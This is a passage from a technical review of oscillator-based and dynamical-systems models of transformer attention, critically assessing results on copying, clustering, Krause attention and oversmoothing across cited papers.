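Nunley's explanation is that attraction moves a token toward a matching context instead of toward what followed it. In the Danube example, the second "u" attends to the first because their angles are similar. The sine update then pulls the second "u" toward the first, but this has little effect because their angles are already close. If the angles match exactly, the sine is zero and the second "u" doesn't move at all. The first "u" can't supply the missing "b" either, because the causal mask keeps information about later characters out of its state.

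Nunley concludes that no choice of attention weights could make pure attraction supply this information. That is probably too strong for a model with several layers. An earlier layer could move some of the angles of "b" toward those of the "u" before it, and the second "u" could then find "b" by those angles, much as an induction head does. The copy-depth results show that the trained models did this poorly, but they don't show that it is impossible.

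### Coupling to the next token

The Frustrated Synchronization Network, or FSN, changes the target of the attraction. When token t attends to token u, it moves toward token u + 1, the successor of u. For one angle, let

δ_u = θ_{u+1} − θ_u

be the step from token u to its successor. Then θ_{u+1} = θ_u + δ_u, and subtracting θ_t and taking the sine gives

sin(θ_{u+1} − θ_t) = sin((θ_u − θ_t) + δ_u).

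The right-hand side has the form of the Kuramoto–Sakaguchi model, in which an added angle, which physicists call a frustration, makes oscillators settle at an offset from one another instead of at the same phase. The angle is constant in the original model, but here it comes from the text and differs for every token u.

Suppose the first "u" in the example is at 40 degrees, the "b" after it is at 100, and the second "u" is also at 40. Ordinary coupling gives sin 0 = 0, so the first "u" exerts no pull on the second. Successor coupling gives sin 60° ≈ 0.87 and pulls the second "u" toward "b". A constant frustration of 60 degrees would have the same effect here but would be wrong wherever the next character was not 60 degrees ahead. The causal mask still holds, because a token can use a successor only if that successor is no later than the token itself.

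The equation explains what the new term does. An ordinary transformer needs an earlier layer to link a token to the one before it, whereas the FSN has that link built in. However, the equation follows directly from the definition of δ_u, so it is not evidence that language models work this way.

The full layer keeps some attraction to the attended token and allows more complicated coupling than a single sine. For each angle, the update is

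a_t = Σ_u A_tu Σ_n [ρ_n sin(n(θ_u − θ_t) + φ_n) + ρ′_n sin(n(θ_{u+1} − θ_t) + φ′_n)],

with n running from 1 to 3. These three terms are called harmonics. The first harmonic pulls an angle toward one resting point, while the second by itself has two resting points on opposite sides of the circle. Together they can make the pull sharper or add repulsion. The coefficients ρ and ρ′ set the strengths, and φ and φ′ are constant frustration angles that training can adjust.

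### Results and a stronger baseline

After 30 epochs on enwik8, the FSN reached 1.6050 bits per character, compared with 1.6258 for a transformer of nearly the same size. The FSN also did better in larger models, though most of these were trained only once or twice. With four million parameters, it reached 1.4600 bits, compared with the transformer's 1.5060. With eight million, it reached 1.4217 after 14 epochs, below the transformer's 1.4368 after 30. Each epoch took the FSN three to four times as long, but at the two larger sizes it needed less total time to match the transformer's average final loss.

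The transformer in the one-million-parameter comparison had four layers with one head each. Nunley describes this as the best configuration found in tuning, but in *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley had already varied the number of heads and layers at the same size, with the same training settings, and found better transformers.

| Model with about one million parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Epochs | Bits per character on enwik8 |
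|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 | 1 | 30 | 1.6258 |
| FSN | 4 | 1 | 30 | 1.6050 |
| Transformer | 4 | 1 | 50 | 1.611 |
| FSN | 4 | 1 | 50 | 1.5953 |
| Kuramoto attention | 6 | 2 | 50 | 1.585 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 | 50 | 1.566 |

The transformer with five layers and three heads beats the FSN by about 0.03 bits, which is more than the FSN's advantage over the original baseline. Even plain Kuramoto attention with six layers and two heads does slightly better than the FSN. The FSN might also improve with more heads and layers, but Nunley does not report that test. Having only one head per layer may particularly hurt a transformer that needs to copy, because a layer that links each token to the previous one has no head left for anything else.

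### Where the improvement appears

The copy-depth results are more informative about the mechanism than the overall loss is. The table gives each model's average loss minus that of the four-layer, one-head transformer after 50 epochs. Negative numbers mean the oscillator model did better.

| Copy depth (characters) | Kuramoto attention | FSN |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | +0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2–3 | +0.017 | −0.003 |
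| 4–7 | +0.035 | −0.072 |
| 8–15 | +0.051 | −0.123 |
| 16–23 | +0.423 | −0.104 |
| 24–32 | +0.077 | −0.142 |

Changing the coupling helped most on characters the model could copy, as the explanation implies. All three FSN runs beat the transformer in every group from depth 4 upward. A general improvement in the model would more likely have lowered the loss at shallow depths too.

The 0.423-bit deficit is less regular than it looks in the table. Nunley found that it came mainly from spikes of 1.28 bits at depth 17, 0.70 at depth 19 and 0.36 at depth 22, and that it was near zero at depths 21 and 24. The spikes correspond to a few windows with long repeated passages. All three Kuramoto runs did badly on these windows, but this does not establish a general relation between copy depth and loss. The FSN remained slightly behind the transformer at depths 19 and 22.

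On Python code, two of three FSN runs beat the transformer, by more at greater copy depths, but the third got stuck at a much higher loss of 1.398 bits. When Nunley doubled the context to 512 characters, the FSN's overall advantage in the one pair of runs compared fell from 0.025 to 0.011 bits. An advantage from better copying might instead have grown, since a longer context contains more to copy.

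It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on oscillators. An ordinary transformer could use the same shortcut if it took each value vector from the token after the one attended to. Nunley did not test such a transformer. If it copied equally well, the successor connection would explain the improvement, and phases and frustration would add little to the explanation.

Nunley also has not fully isolated the effect of the successor term within the FSN. Removing the term raised the loss by 0.076 bits, more than any other removal in the same set of short tests, but this result comes from a single run of two epochs. Kuramoto attention lacks the term and trained for 50 epochs, but it also lacks the FSN's harmonics, so comparing it with the FSN does not isolate the term's effect.

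### Reading the coefficients

Nunley calls the attention pathway "directly inspectable" because every coefficient in the coupling formula has a name and a known effect in the theory of synchronization. In the trained model, the first harmonic of the coupling to the attended token strengthens with depth, while the second and third weaken. The deepest layer therefore comes closest to the plain sine of the Kuramoto model, while earlier layers combine all three harmonics. Some of the higher harmonics have small negative coefficients in the last two layers, which Nunley interprets as repulsion that moves a token from one resting point to another. Coupling to the successor keeps a strong first harmonic in every layer.

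The starting values explain some of this pattern. Nunley began training with a coefficient of about 0.82 for the successor's first harmonic and 0.18 for the attended token's, so the successor term was already strong before training. The higher harmonics began at zero. Nunley describes the model as pruning the successor's higher harmonics with depth, but in the deeper layers they may never have grown. The differences between layers are better evidence of learning, because every layer started with the same strengths.

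A coefficient's sign also doesn't determine whether two tokens attract, because the gate that follows the coupling can reverse the direction of each angle's movement. The gate depends on the current token, and the trained model had gates of both signs, so a positive coefficient can produce repulsion on some inputs. Nunley's plots also average the coefficients over all 176 angles, which can hide differences between angles.

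The constant frustration angles turned out to be unnecessary for the final result. Without them, the model reached 1.6031 bits, no worse than the full version's 1.6050, and it copied long passages equally well. The angles helped only early in training. Nunley writes in the main text that this version lacks only those angles, but in an appendix that it lacks the whole harmonic kernel. If the appendix is right, the higher harmonics are unnecessary too, including the ones that supposedly move tokens between resting points.

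The feed-forward block poses a more basic problem. The model lets angles accumulate from layer to layer without resetting them after a full turn. Angles of 10 and 370 degrees mark the same point on the circle and have the same sine and cosine, so the coupling formula gives the same result for both. But the feed-forward block receives the raw numbers and can respond differently to each. Two tokens that look perfectly synchronized can therefore behave differently in the same layer.

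The model uses this extra information. When Nunley gave the feed-forward block only periodic functions of the angles, the loss after two epochs was 0.018 bits higher, even though the restricted block had about three times as many parameters. Nunley also replaced the block with learned averages of the phases, which left only oscillator components. The loss after 30 epochs was 1.6452 bits, 0.040 higher than the full FSN's, and one of the three runs failed during training.

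The coupling formula thus covers only part of the network. It has 12 coefficients for each angle in each layer, or about 8,400 in the one-million-parameter model, which is less than one percent of the parameters. These coefficients are the same for every input, so they cannot show which earlier word affected a particular prediction. That depends on the attention weights, which an ordinary attention map already displays.

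The coefficients would be more useful if they predicted the effect of a change. A researcher could reverse the sign of the last layer's negative third harmonic and check whether the model gets worse at moving toward a copied character. Nunley says that controlled experiments that remove the higher harmonics and the signed gates remain to be done. The named coefficients describe the layer's formula accurately, but no one has yet shown that they explain a particular behavior.

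### Oscillators for other purposes

Most other oscillator networks have different goals. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced standard neurons with vectors that rotate on a sphere to group the features of an object, resist misleading changes to images and solve Sudoku puzzles. Their models performed better without the symmetric connections that would guarantee an energy function. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) reports difficulty training the original version on a harder set of Sudoku puzzles and uses a modified one. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Kuramoto Oscillatory Phase Encoding*, added phases to image transformers to make them learn faster. The benefit disappeared when they kept the phases fixed, so it came from the synchronization and not just the extra inputs.

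Hays (2026), in *Selective Synchronization Attention*, claims better interpretability. In this design, two tokens exchange information only if their natural frequencies are close enough for them to lock together, so many attention weights should be exactly zero. Hays argues that one could inspect a trained network to see which tokens are in phase. But the experiments use only randomly initialized blocks, so they cannot show whether training would produce meaningful groups of in-phase tokens. In these untrained blocks, small starting weights put most phases close together, and most pairs of tokens lock.

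*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) proposes running attention on physical oscillators to use less energy than digital chips. The oscillators are pulled toward fixed reference points, and the positions where they settle determine the attention weights. The paper proves that each oscillator has only one stable position unless the pulls cancel exactly. In simulation, oscillator attention matched softmax attention at recognizing spoken keywords but was worse at predicting text.

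One of their smaller experiments also shows the limits of attention maps. They trained a model to choose the verb form that agrees with a sentence's subject. Nearly all its errors involved "fish" or "deer", which have the same form in the singular and plural. The verb attended to the correct subject even in these cases, so the map gave no sign of the error.

### Predicting where a model will fail

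The oscillators that Pasqualetti and Guo use have no natural frequencies, and their attention weights always sum to one. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, add frequencies and obtain a layer with a threshold, which makes its behavior easier to test. They call it a radio head. For each token i, the layer represents one oscillator, the receiver, which responds to earlier tokens. Two quantities determine the effect of an earlier token j:

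- The gain G_ij measures how well the token's content matches what token i is looking for.
- The detuning Δ_ij = α_i − ε(i − j) is the difference between the receiver's frequency and that of token j, which falls by ε with every new token.

The attention weight is

K²G_ij² / ((K r_i)² + Δ_ij²),

where K is the coupling strength and r_i measures how strongly the receiver has synchronized. If K is above the threshold

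K_c = (Σ_j G_ij²/Δ_ij²)^(−1/2),

the receiver locks and its weights sum to one. Below the threshold, r_i is zero and the weights sum to (K/K_c)², which is less than one. The receiver can then give a weak response when nothing relevant has appeared, whereas softmax must always distribute a full unit of attention.

With only one earlier token, the receiver locks if the magnitude of the detuning is less than KG. If KG = 0.8, the token receives a weight of 1 at a detuning of 0.4 and a weight of (0.8/1.6)² = 0.25 at a detuning of 1.6. The layer computes these weights from the formula without simulating the oscillators.

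Arola-Fernández and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the copying task that induction heads perform. They trained on sequences of 32 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 1,024. Detuning grows with a token's age, so the theory implies a maximum distance, (α + KG)/ε, beyond which the receiver can no longer lock. The calculated distance was about 50 tokens for four of the trained networks and 170 for the fifth. On sequences of 128 tokens, the fifth network kept nearly all its accuracy, while the others lost about half. In every network, accuracy on longer sequences matched the fraction of answers within locking range.

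This is a much stronger result than naming the coefficients of a trained layer. The calculation used quantities inside the networks to identify which one of the five would work at 128 tokens. Test scores at 32 tokens could not have shown this, because all five networks had learned the task at that length.

In another task, the network had to count how many times a token had appeared before. Below the locking threshold, each copy of the token adds to the total weight, so the total can represent a count. Once the receiver locks, the total stays at one however many copies there are. Training kept the receivers well below the threshold.

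The researchers then multiplied K by a factor c and divided the layer's output by c. Below the threshold, these changes cancel and the output stays the same. But the total weight grows as K², so doubling K cuts the number of copies needed to reach the threshold to roughly a quarter. For values of c from 1 to 40, the networks nearly always counted correctly below the threshold the theory predicted and almost never above it.

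Arola-Fernández and colleagues also trained models with 1.1 to 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. At the training length of 128 tokens, a radio-head model had a perplexity of 6.99, close to the 6.93 of a softmax transformer. At 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 9.42, while the transformer's was 79.9. The transformer encoded word order by rotation, as Llama does, which often works poorly beyond the training length. A simpler method, a distance penalty like the one Xu and colleagues used, also worked well on longer texts in their tests, so the oscillators aren't needed for this benefit. However, the simpler method doesn't provide a threshold that predicts when the network will fail.

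The successful predictions about copying and counting come from networks with at most 100,000 parameters and tasks with known solutions. In the language models, the researchers identified which receivers locked and which stayed silent, but did not use this to predict errors on particular words. The locking threshold also depends on the layer's special weight formula, so it does not apply to a pretrained softmax transformer.

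## Experiments: models built from the clustering and differential-equation theories

Other researchers have built models based on the clustering theorems and on treating depth as time. They disagree about whether clustering helps. One group relies on it to classify film reviews, while another limits it to keep tokens distinct.

### Attending only to the highest score

Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2024), in *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis*, study a transformer without feed-forward blocks. Each token attends only to the token with the highest score, or equally to several if they tie. This rule, called hardmax, is the limit of the softmax as β goes to infinity. In the simplest version, the score is the dot product of two token states, and layer k moves token i by the rule

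z_i(k+1) = z_i(k) + (α/(1+α)) (m_i − z_i(k)).

Here m_i is the state of the highest-scoring token, or the average state if several tokens tie, and α is a positive number. With α = 0.5, token i moves a third of the way to m_i in each layer.

Longer vectors have larger dot products, so a token's score with another token can be higher than its score with itself. On the sphere, where all lengths are equal, every token's highest score would be with itself, and no token would move. Alcalde and colleagues therefore let the lengths differ and normalize by dividing by a constant.

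A token that scores itself highest attends only to itself and stops moving. Alcalde and colleagues call such a token a leader and prove that it remains one in every later layer. If the tokens start at distinct points away from the origin, they also prove that:

- every token converges to one of a finite number of points
- the leaders stop at the corners of a convex polytope, one at each corner, after finitely many layers
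- any other cluster point is the point on some face of the polytope that is nearest to the origin.

One of their examples has tokens at (−1, 1), (0, 3) and (12, 4), with α = 0.5. Only the third is a leader at the start. The first token's score is 3 for the second token and 2 for itself, so it moves toward the second, while the second moves toward the third. After one layer, the first token is at (−0.67, 1.67) and the second is at (4, 3.33). The first token's score is now 3.2 for itself and 2.9 for the second, so it has become a leader and stays where it is. The second later joins the third, leaving two clusters that never merge.

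The proof treats layers as discrete steps, so it doesn't rely on approximating them by a smooth flow. It does assume one head, the same weights in every layer, an OV matrix that is a multiple of the identity, and a symmetric QK matrix with positive eigenvalues. The theorem gives no general rate of convergence, but a token that keeps following one leader approaches it quickly. With α = 0.5, 4 percent of the original distance remains after eight layers.

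### A classifier for film reviews

Alcalde and colleagues used this model to decide whether reviews from IMDb, a film website, were positive or negative. Their classifier has three parts:

- An encoder gives each of 121,296 words a vector with d entries.
- Eight hardmax layers move these vectors. They all share a single trained number, α.
- A decoder averages the final vectors and uses a linear formula to turn the average into a score, with positive scores indicating positive reviews.

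The models were trained on 35,000 reviews and tested on another 15,000, each cut or padded to 128 words. Training used a softmax at β = 1,000 because hardmax has no useful gradient. Switching back to hardmax left the training loss almost unchanged. Accuracy on the test reviews rose from about 80 percent with d = 2 to about 90 percent with d = 16.

With d = 2, the classifier has about 243,000 trained parameters, and all but four are coordinates of words. It doesn't encode word order, so shuffling the words in a review would not change the prediction.

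The theorem makes the classifier's output easy to break down. Once the tokens have reached their leaders, the output is the average of the leaders' scores, weighted by the number of tokens at each leader. Suppose 40 tokens end at a leader with a score of 3 and the other 88 at a leader with a score of −1. The average is (120 − 88)/128 = 0.25, so the classifier labels the review positive. A neutral word such as "the" contributes the score of whichever leader it joined.

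In a positive review that Alcalde and colleagues plot, the leaders are "amazing", "get", "torture" and "time". In a negative one, they are "dark", "perfect", "issue" and "Avoid". The words that express an opinion are farthest from the line between positive and negative. Across the test set, the most frequent leaders include "great", "worst", "waste", "love" and "awful", but also "money", "year", "people" and "found". This list includes only leaders far from the dividing line in correctly classified reviews. Those leaders have strongly positive or negative scores, so the selection favors words that express sentiment.

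### How far the interpretation goes

Alcalde and colleagues call the classifier "fully interpretable". They base this description on the theorem, the model's small number of parts and examples of leader words. The description is certainly faithful to the model, because they built the model to follow the equation, but it is less clear that clustering accounts for the model's accuracy.

Reviews average 6 leaders with d = 2, 19 with d = 4, 50 with d = 8 and 75 with d = 16. Nearly all of them are leaders from the start, so they never move. In the most accurate version, d = 16, attention leaves more than half of the 128 tokens where the encoder put them. Alcalde and colleagues suggest that more entries allow richer clustering patterns, but they also note that the larger encoder has more parameters to train.

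Removing the eight layers would give a simple baseline for separating these explanations. The classifier would then give each word a fixed score and average the scores, which is even easier to interpret. The 2024 version of the work doesn't compare its model with this or any other classifier. It also doesn't intervene on the leaders to test whether predictions depend on them as much as the interpretation implies. One such test would compare the effect of deleting leader words with the effect of deleting an equal number of other words.

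### Weights that change smoothly with depth

The hardmax model uses the same weights in every layer, which lowers performance in language models. Tong and colleagues avoid this in their smooth-weight transformer, DiffEqFormer. For each weight matrix, a small neural network takes the depth t and outputs the whole matrix, so neighboring layers have similar but not identical weights. Attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, as in a plain Euler step.

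The table gives perplexities for DiffEqFormer and for standard transformers with the same number of layers, heads and entries per token state. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and OpenWebText is a larger collection of web pages.

| Model size and text | Standard transformer | Shared weights | DiffEqFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small, WikiText-103 | 22.87 | 36.27 | 22.84 |
| GPT-medium, WikiText-103 | 23.38 | 32.95 | 21.94 |
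| GPT-small, OpenWebText | 22.60 | not reported | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium, OpenWebText | 17.85 | not reported | 17.67 |
| GPT-large, OpenWebText | 15.64 | not reported | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B, OpenWebText | 10.17 | not reported | 9.68 |

Smooth weights evidently don't have to make a language model worse. The small advantage over standard transformers is harder to interpret, because the networks that generate the weights add many trainable parameters. At the medium size, DiffEqFormer can have 1.86 billion, compared with 345 million for GPT. After training, one can compute each layer's weights once, and running the model then takes the same amount of computation as running GPT. At the large size, DiffEqFormer also needed a different optimizer setting. With the usual one, its perplexity was 15.89, worse than GPT's. The comparison with Llama used the new setting for both models, although that setting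 had made the large GPT worse.

Tong and colleagues also trained a model with 18 steps, then fine-tuned it with 9, 12, 18 or 24 steps by evaluating the weight functions at different depths. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, the versions with 12 or more steps beat a 24-layer GPT. This is a practical benefit of the design, but the evidence for a continuous flow would be stronger if the output hardly changed when they altered the number of steps without further training.

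### Growing eigenvalues and missing clusters

DiffEqFormer's QK and OV eigenvalues grow toward the last layers. Tong and colleagues infer that attention becomes sharper with depth, because larger QK eigenvalues make the attention scores vary more. Many of the OV eigenvalues in the last layers are positive, which circuit researchers take as a sign of copying.

Large eigenvalues in the last layers imply widely spread scores for typical token states of a given size, but small eigenvalues in earlier layers do not imply that attention there is even unless the matrix is symmetric. For example, a matrix with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, yet it gives a score of 5 between the states (1, 0) and (0, 1).

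The growth conflicts with the clustering theorems that assume constant weights. To test whether this matters, Tong and colleagues simulated 40 points in three dimensions, with one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. They drew random query, key and value matrices and multiplied them by a factor f(t) over 20 units of time. When f stayed at ½, the points formed clusters. When f rose linearly from 0 to ½, clusters began to form. When f rose faster than linearly, staying small for most of the run and growing near the end, the points generally stayed scattered.

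Tong and colleagues conclude that growing weights inhibit clustering, but their runs also differed in the total attraction that attention applied to the points. This total, f summed over the whole run, was 10 for the constant schedule, 5 for the linear one, 2.5 for a cubic and 2 for a fourth-power schedule. The last two may have had too little total attraction to form clusters, whether or not the weights were growing. Keeping the total equal across schedules would separate the two explanations. They also ran a schedule that fell from ½ to 0, with a total of 3.3, but draw no conclusion from it.

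The simulation used none of DiffEqFormer's trained weights, only a rough imitation of their growth, so it does not test whether the trained model forms clusters. Measuring the distances between the trained model's token states at each layer would show this directly.

Tong and colleagues add that clustered outputs would make little sense in a model that predicts the next word at every position. Geshkovski and colleagues interpret clustering as a sign that only a few outcomes are possible. Both can be right about different tasks, since a model that fills in one blank has to produce a single answer, while a model that predicts each next word has to produce a different prediction at almost every position.

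### Scoring words by sensitivity

Tong and colleagues also use Lyapunov exponents to score how strongly each word in a text affects the output at the last word. Calculating the exponents for the whole model would be impractical, because 1,000 tokens with 768 entries each make 768,000 variables. They instead take one pair of tokens at a time and solve

dY_ij/dt = J_ij Y_ij.

J_ij is the matrix of derivatives of token j's velocity with respect to token i's state, and Y_ij starts as the identity matrix. The faster Y_ij grows, the higher the score of token i.

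The attention part of J_ij is proportional to the weight that token j gives to token i. It also depends on how much token i's value differs from the weighted average that token j receives. An attention map shows only the weight. If token i's value equals the average, a small change in the attention on token i has no effect on the output, even if its weight is high.

However, the equation ignores indirect effects. When an induction head completes "A B … A", the first A affects the prediction through the state of B, but the equation for the two A's includes only what passes directly between them. Y_ij also differs from the derivative of token j's final state with respect to token i's input. Y_ij starts at the identity, while the derivative starts at zero because changing one input token doesn't change the others. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients during training,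 gives the correct derivative and includes every indirect path. Tong and colleagues compare their scores only with attention maps.

Their evidence consists of five highlighted passages. In a text about the pop group BIGBANG, where the next word is "its", the method highlights the group's name. In a report on a Go player, where the next word is "match", it highlights "match" in "five-match" and "after". In a passage about sleep in fruit flies, where the next word is "sleep", it highlights "sleep" but also gives "mammalian" a score they think may be too high.

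These highlights look sensible, but a reader who knows the next word could justify many different highlights. The equation measures how the last token's state responds to changes. It doesn't include the next word, so the highlights would be the same if the text had continued differently. Tong and colleagues also report no causal check, such as deleting "BIGBANG" and measuring how much the probability of "its" falls. Without one, the method is a plausible way to highlight words, but there is little evidence that it identifies what the model uses.

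### Limiting attention to prevent collapse

*Krause Synchronization Transformers* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) treats clustering into a single group as a problem to prevent. Its design comes from the Krause model of how opinions spread, in which people move to the average opinion of those who already think similarly. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. If they listen only to people within 0.3 of their own opinion, they form two lasting groups, at 0.05 and 0.95, whereas they all meet at 0.5 if they listen to everyone.

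Krause attention makes three changes to ordinary attention. It gives token j a weight proportional to

exp(−|q_i − k_j|²/(2σ²)),

where σ is a trained distance scale. It also limits each token to a window of neighboring positions, and within that window it keeps only the k highest weights.

The distance formula is equivalent to ordinary attention with β = 1/σ² and an extra factor that reduces the weight of long keys. Expanding the square gives |q_i|² + |k_j|² − 2 q_i · k_j, and the |q_i|² term cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one. If all keys have the same length, as in the sphere model with identity weights, the two formulas give identical weights. Distance-based weights alone therefore do not prevent a single cluster from forming.

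Any protection has to come from the window and the limit of k, and neither matches the Krause model exactly. The window selects tokens by their position in the image or text, not by how similar their states are. The limit of k excludes distant groups only if enough similar tokens are available. A token with no similar neighbors still attends to k others, whereas an isolated person in the Krause model would listen to no one else.

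Liu and colleagues prove that groups already outside each other's range persist and tighten. They cite earlier work on opinion models to explain why such groups should form, but they do not prove that tokens in a transformer form them.

### What the better results show

In image classifiers, Krause attention improved accuracy while using about 30 percent less computation. The smallest model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.75 to 93.81 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, one mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 74.04 to 75.69 percent. Tests with parts removed help identify the cause of the improvement. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for one model, trained with and without a common technique that blends pairs of training images.

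| Attention | Accuracy without blending (percent) | Accuracy with blending (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.33 | 93.33 |
| Distance weights only | 87.28 | 94.06 |
| Distance weights and limit of k | 87.55 | 93.96 |
| Distance weights and window | 91.85 | 95.59 |
| All three | 92.16 | 95.20 |

When the training images are not blended, distance weights alone add about five points of accuracy, even though every token still interacts with every other. The window adds most of the remaining gain. The limit of k, which comes closest to restricting interaction to similar opinions, adds at most 0.3 points and slightly lowers accuracy when the images are blended.

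A window could help for reasons unrelated to collapse, because neighboring parts of a photograph usually belong together. Liu and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing Swin transformers, which already use windows. Replacing only the dot-product scores with distances raised accuracy from 90.73 to 91.09 percent in one Swin model and from 90.21 to 91.13 in another. On the project page for the version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, they also report that a better encoding of position reduces the advantage of Krause attention in the largest CIFAR-10 model from 2.9 points to 1.6.

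Results on generating images are harder to reconcile with the theory. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the full version had a loss of 0.5652 bits per dimension, slightly better than ordinary attention's 0.5685. But the lowest loss, 0.5593, came from a slower version without the window or the limit of k, the two restrictions meant to prevent collapse.

Liu and colleagues kept ordinary attention in large language models and added Krause attention alongside it, because language often requires connections between distant words. After fine-tuning, Llama with both kinds of attention scored 63.27 percent on MultiNLI, compared with 59.53 percent for Llama fine-tuned with ordinary attention alone. Both models scored 41.67 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge.

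The combined model also gave less attention to the first token. Language models often give this token a large share of their attention regardless of its meaning, which is called an attention sink. Liu and colleagues attribute sinks to the same global synchronization that makes tokens collapse. But the added pathway has a window of 32 tokens, so most tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first one through it. This limit explains at least part of the decrease, so the result doesn't establish what causes sinks in ordinary models.

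Better performance alone cannot confirm the theory's account of ordinary transformers. The hardmax classifier also performs reasonably well, and its designers attribute this to the clustering that Krause attention is meant to limit. Liu and colleagues show that attention maps become nearly identical in the deeper layers of an ordinary image transformer, but these maps do not measure how similar the token states are.

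A closer test would give ordinary dot-product attention the same window and limit of k, then measure the similarity of token states at every layer in each version. If preventing collapse explains the improvement, accuracy should rise most where the restrictions keep token states most distinct, and little in models whose tokens were not already collapsing.

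## Measurements: do pretrained models cluster, collapse or retrieve as predicted?

Researchers have measured ordinary pretrained transformers to see whether they follow the predicted dynamics, since models built to follow a dynamical rule cannot show this. They have looked for clustering and collapse, middle layers that do little, and attention heads that behave like a Hopfield memory. Most of these measurements test fidelity, and the results often depend on which parts of the model the researchers left in place.

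### Token similarities in ALBERT

For their ALBERT histogram, Geshkovski and colleagues computed the inner product of every pair of token states in a single prompt. A prompt of 512 tokens has about 131,000 such pairs. The inner products rose toward 1 over the model's 24 layers. When they kept applying the same shared layer, the inner products were even more concentrated near 1 by layer 48.

The result meets the fidelity test for one prompt and one model, but ALBERT is unusually close to the theory. It reuses its weights, normalizes after attention as the sphere model does, and has no causal mask. GPT-type models differ on all three points. The extra 24 layers show what the trained layer does when repeated, but ALBERT was not trained to run that long, so they are weak evidence of how it fills in a blank.

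The histogram is also weak evidence about what ALBERT learned. In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues found that clustering looks much the same with random weights as with identity weights. An untrained copy of ALBERT would therefore be a useful baseline. If its histogram also moved toward 1, the clustering would come from the architecture rather than from training.

Token states can also have high inner products without forming clusters. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors at right angles to one another. Any two states then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but their individual parts are completely different, and a later layer could easily read those parts. Subtracting the average state before computing the similarities would distinguish this case from real clustering.

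### GPT-2 with and without its other parts

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tested a theory with fewer restrictions on the weights. Their equation has one attention head with constant weights and no normalization, so token states can grow or shrink. The outcome depends on the QK matrix W and on A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where V is the value matrix. If A is symmetric, the distances between tokens, measured in a way that depends on A, never shrink when all of A's eigenvalues are positive and never grow when all are negative. In the negative case, every token converges to zero if W is also symmetric with only positive eigenvalues.

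With identity weights, A is also the identity, so the theorem implies that distances never shrink. On the sphere, the same weights draw all tokens together. These results are compatible because tokens can move farther apart while their directions become more similar. States at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are 1 apart, with an angle of 53 degrees between them. If they move to (10, 1) and (10, −1), the distance doubles but the angle falls to 11 degrees. Pham and colleagues use "divergence" for this kind of growth and report that diverging tokens tend to form a few groups whose members head in similar directions.

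They tested the theory on GPT-2 and on a 24-layer model trained on WikiText-103. They constrained the second model's weights during training so that the symmetric parts of A and W had eigenvalues of the required signs.

| Model | Weights | Normalization and feed-forward blocks | Change across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText model | Constrained to converge | Removed | States shrink steadily |
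| WikiText model | Constrained to diverge | Removed | States grow and form groups by direction |
| WikiText model | Constrained to diverge | Kept | Groups by direction persist in later layers |
| GPT-2 | As trained | Removed | Lengths and distances grow exponentially |
| GPT-2 | As trained | Kept | Lengths and distances rise early, then level off or fall |

Only the last row describes a complete model with ordinary weights, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that its result departs from their theory. The exponential growth in the stripped version of GPT-2 is weak support. Without normalization, each layer adds an output roughly proportional to the size of its input, so such growth would be unsurprising under many theories.

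Unmodified GPT-2 provides some visual evidence of clustering. When Pham and colleagues projected the tokens' paths onto two dimensions, the paths through the later layers formed groups with similar shapes. But tokens that are close together in the projection can be far apart in the hundreds of dimensions it leaves out.

The theorems about distance apply only when all of A's eigenvalues have the same sign. In GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama-2 13B, almost exactly half of the eigenvalues of A's symmetric part were positive, as were 46 to 52 percent of those of W's. Pham and colleagues therefore relied on simulations with random weights to classify these models as divergent. A copy of GPT-2 XL with its weights reset to random values gave the same percentages as the trained one, so this count can't be used to detect anything that training changed.

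Pham and colleagues' performance tests come closer to an intervention. On WikiText-103, averaged over five runs, validation perplexity was 31.12 for models constrained to diverge, 31.63 for unconstrained models, 31.91 for models with an even mix of signs in A, and 32.24 for models constrained to converge. The order was the same for character prediction and photograph classification. This fits the claim that convergence is harmful. But they plotted token distances for these constrained models only after removing normalization and the feed-forward blocks, so it is unclear whether tokens converged in the complete models that produced the scores. The constraints also tie each head's value matrix to its QK matrix, which could affect performance in other ways.

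### Smoothing depends on the OV eigenvalues

Many papers use the term oversmoothing for token states that become more alike with depth. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, challenge the claim that transformers always do this. They analyze the update

X(k+1) = X(k) + A X(k) H.

Each row of X is a token state, and H is the OV matrix, transposed to fit this layout. A is now the attention matrix. A and H are the same in every layer.

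The update multiplies each component of X by a factor 1 + λ_H λ_A, where λ_H is an eigenvalue of H and λ_A is an eigenvalue of A. Because each row of A sums to one, the largest eigenvalue of A is 1. This eigenvalue corresponds to the component that all tokens share, and the others correspond to differences between tokens. After many layers, the component with the largest factor dominates.

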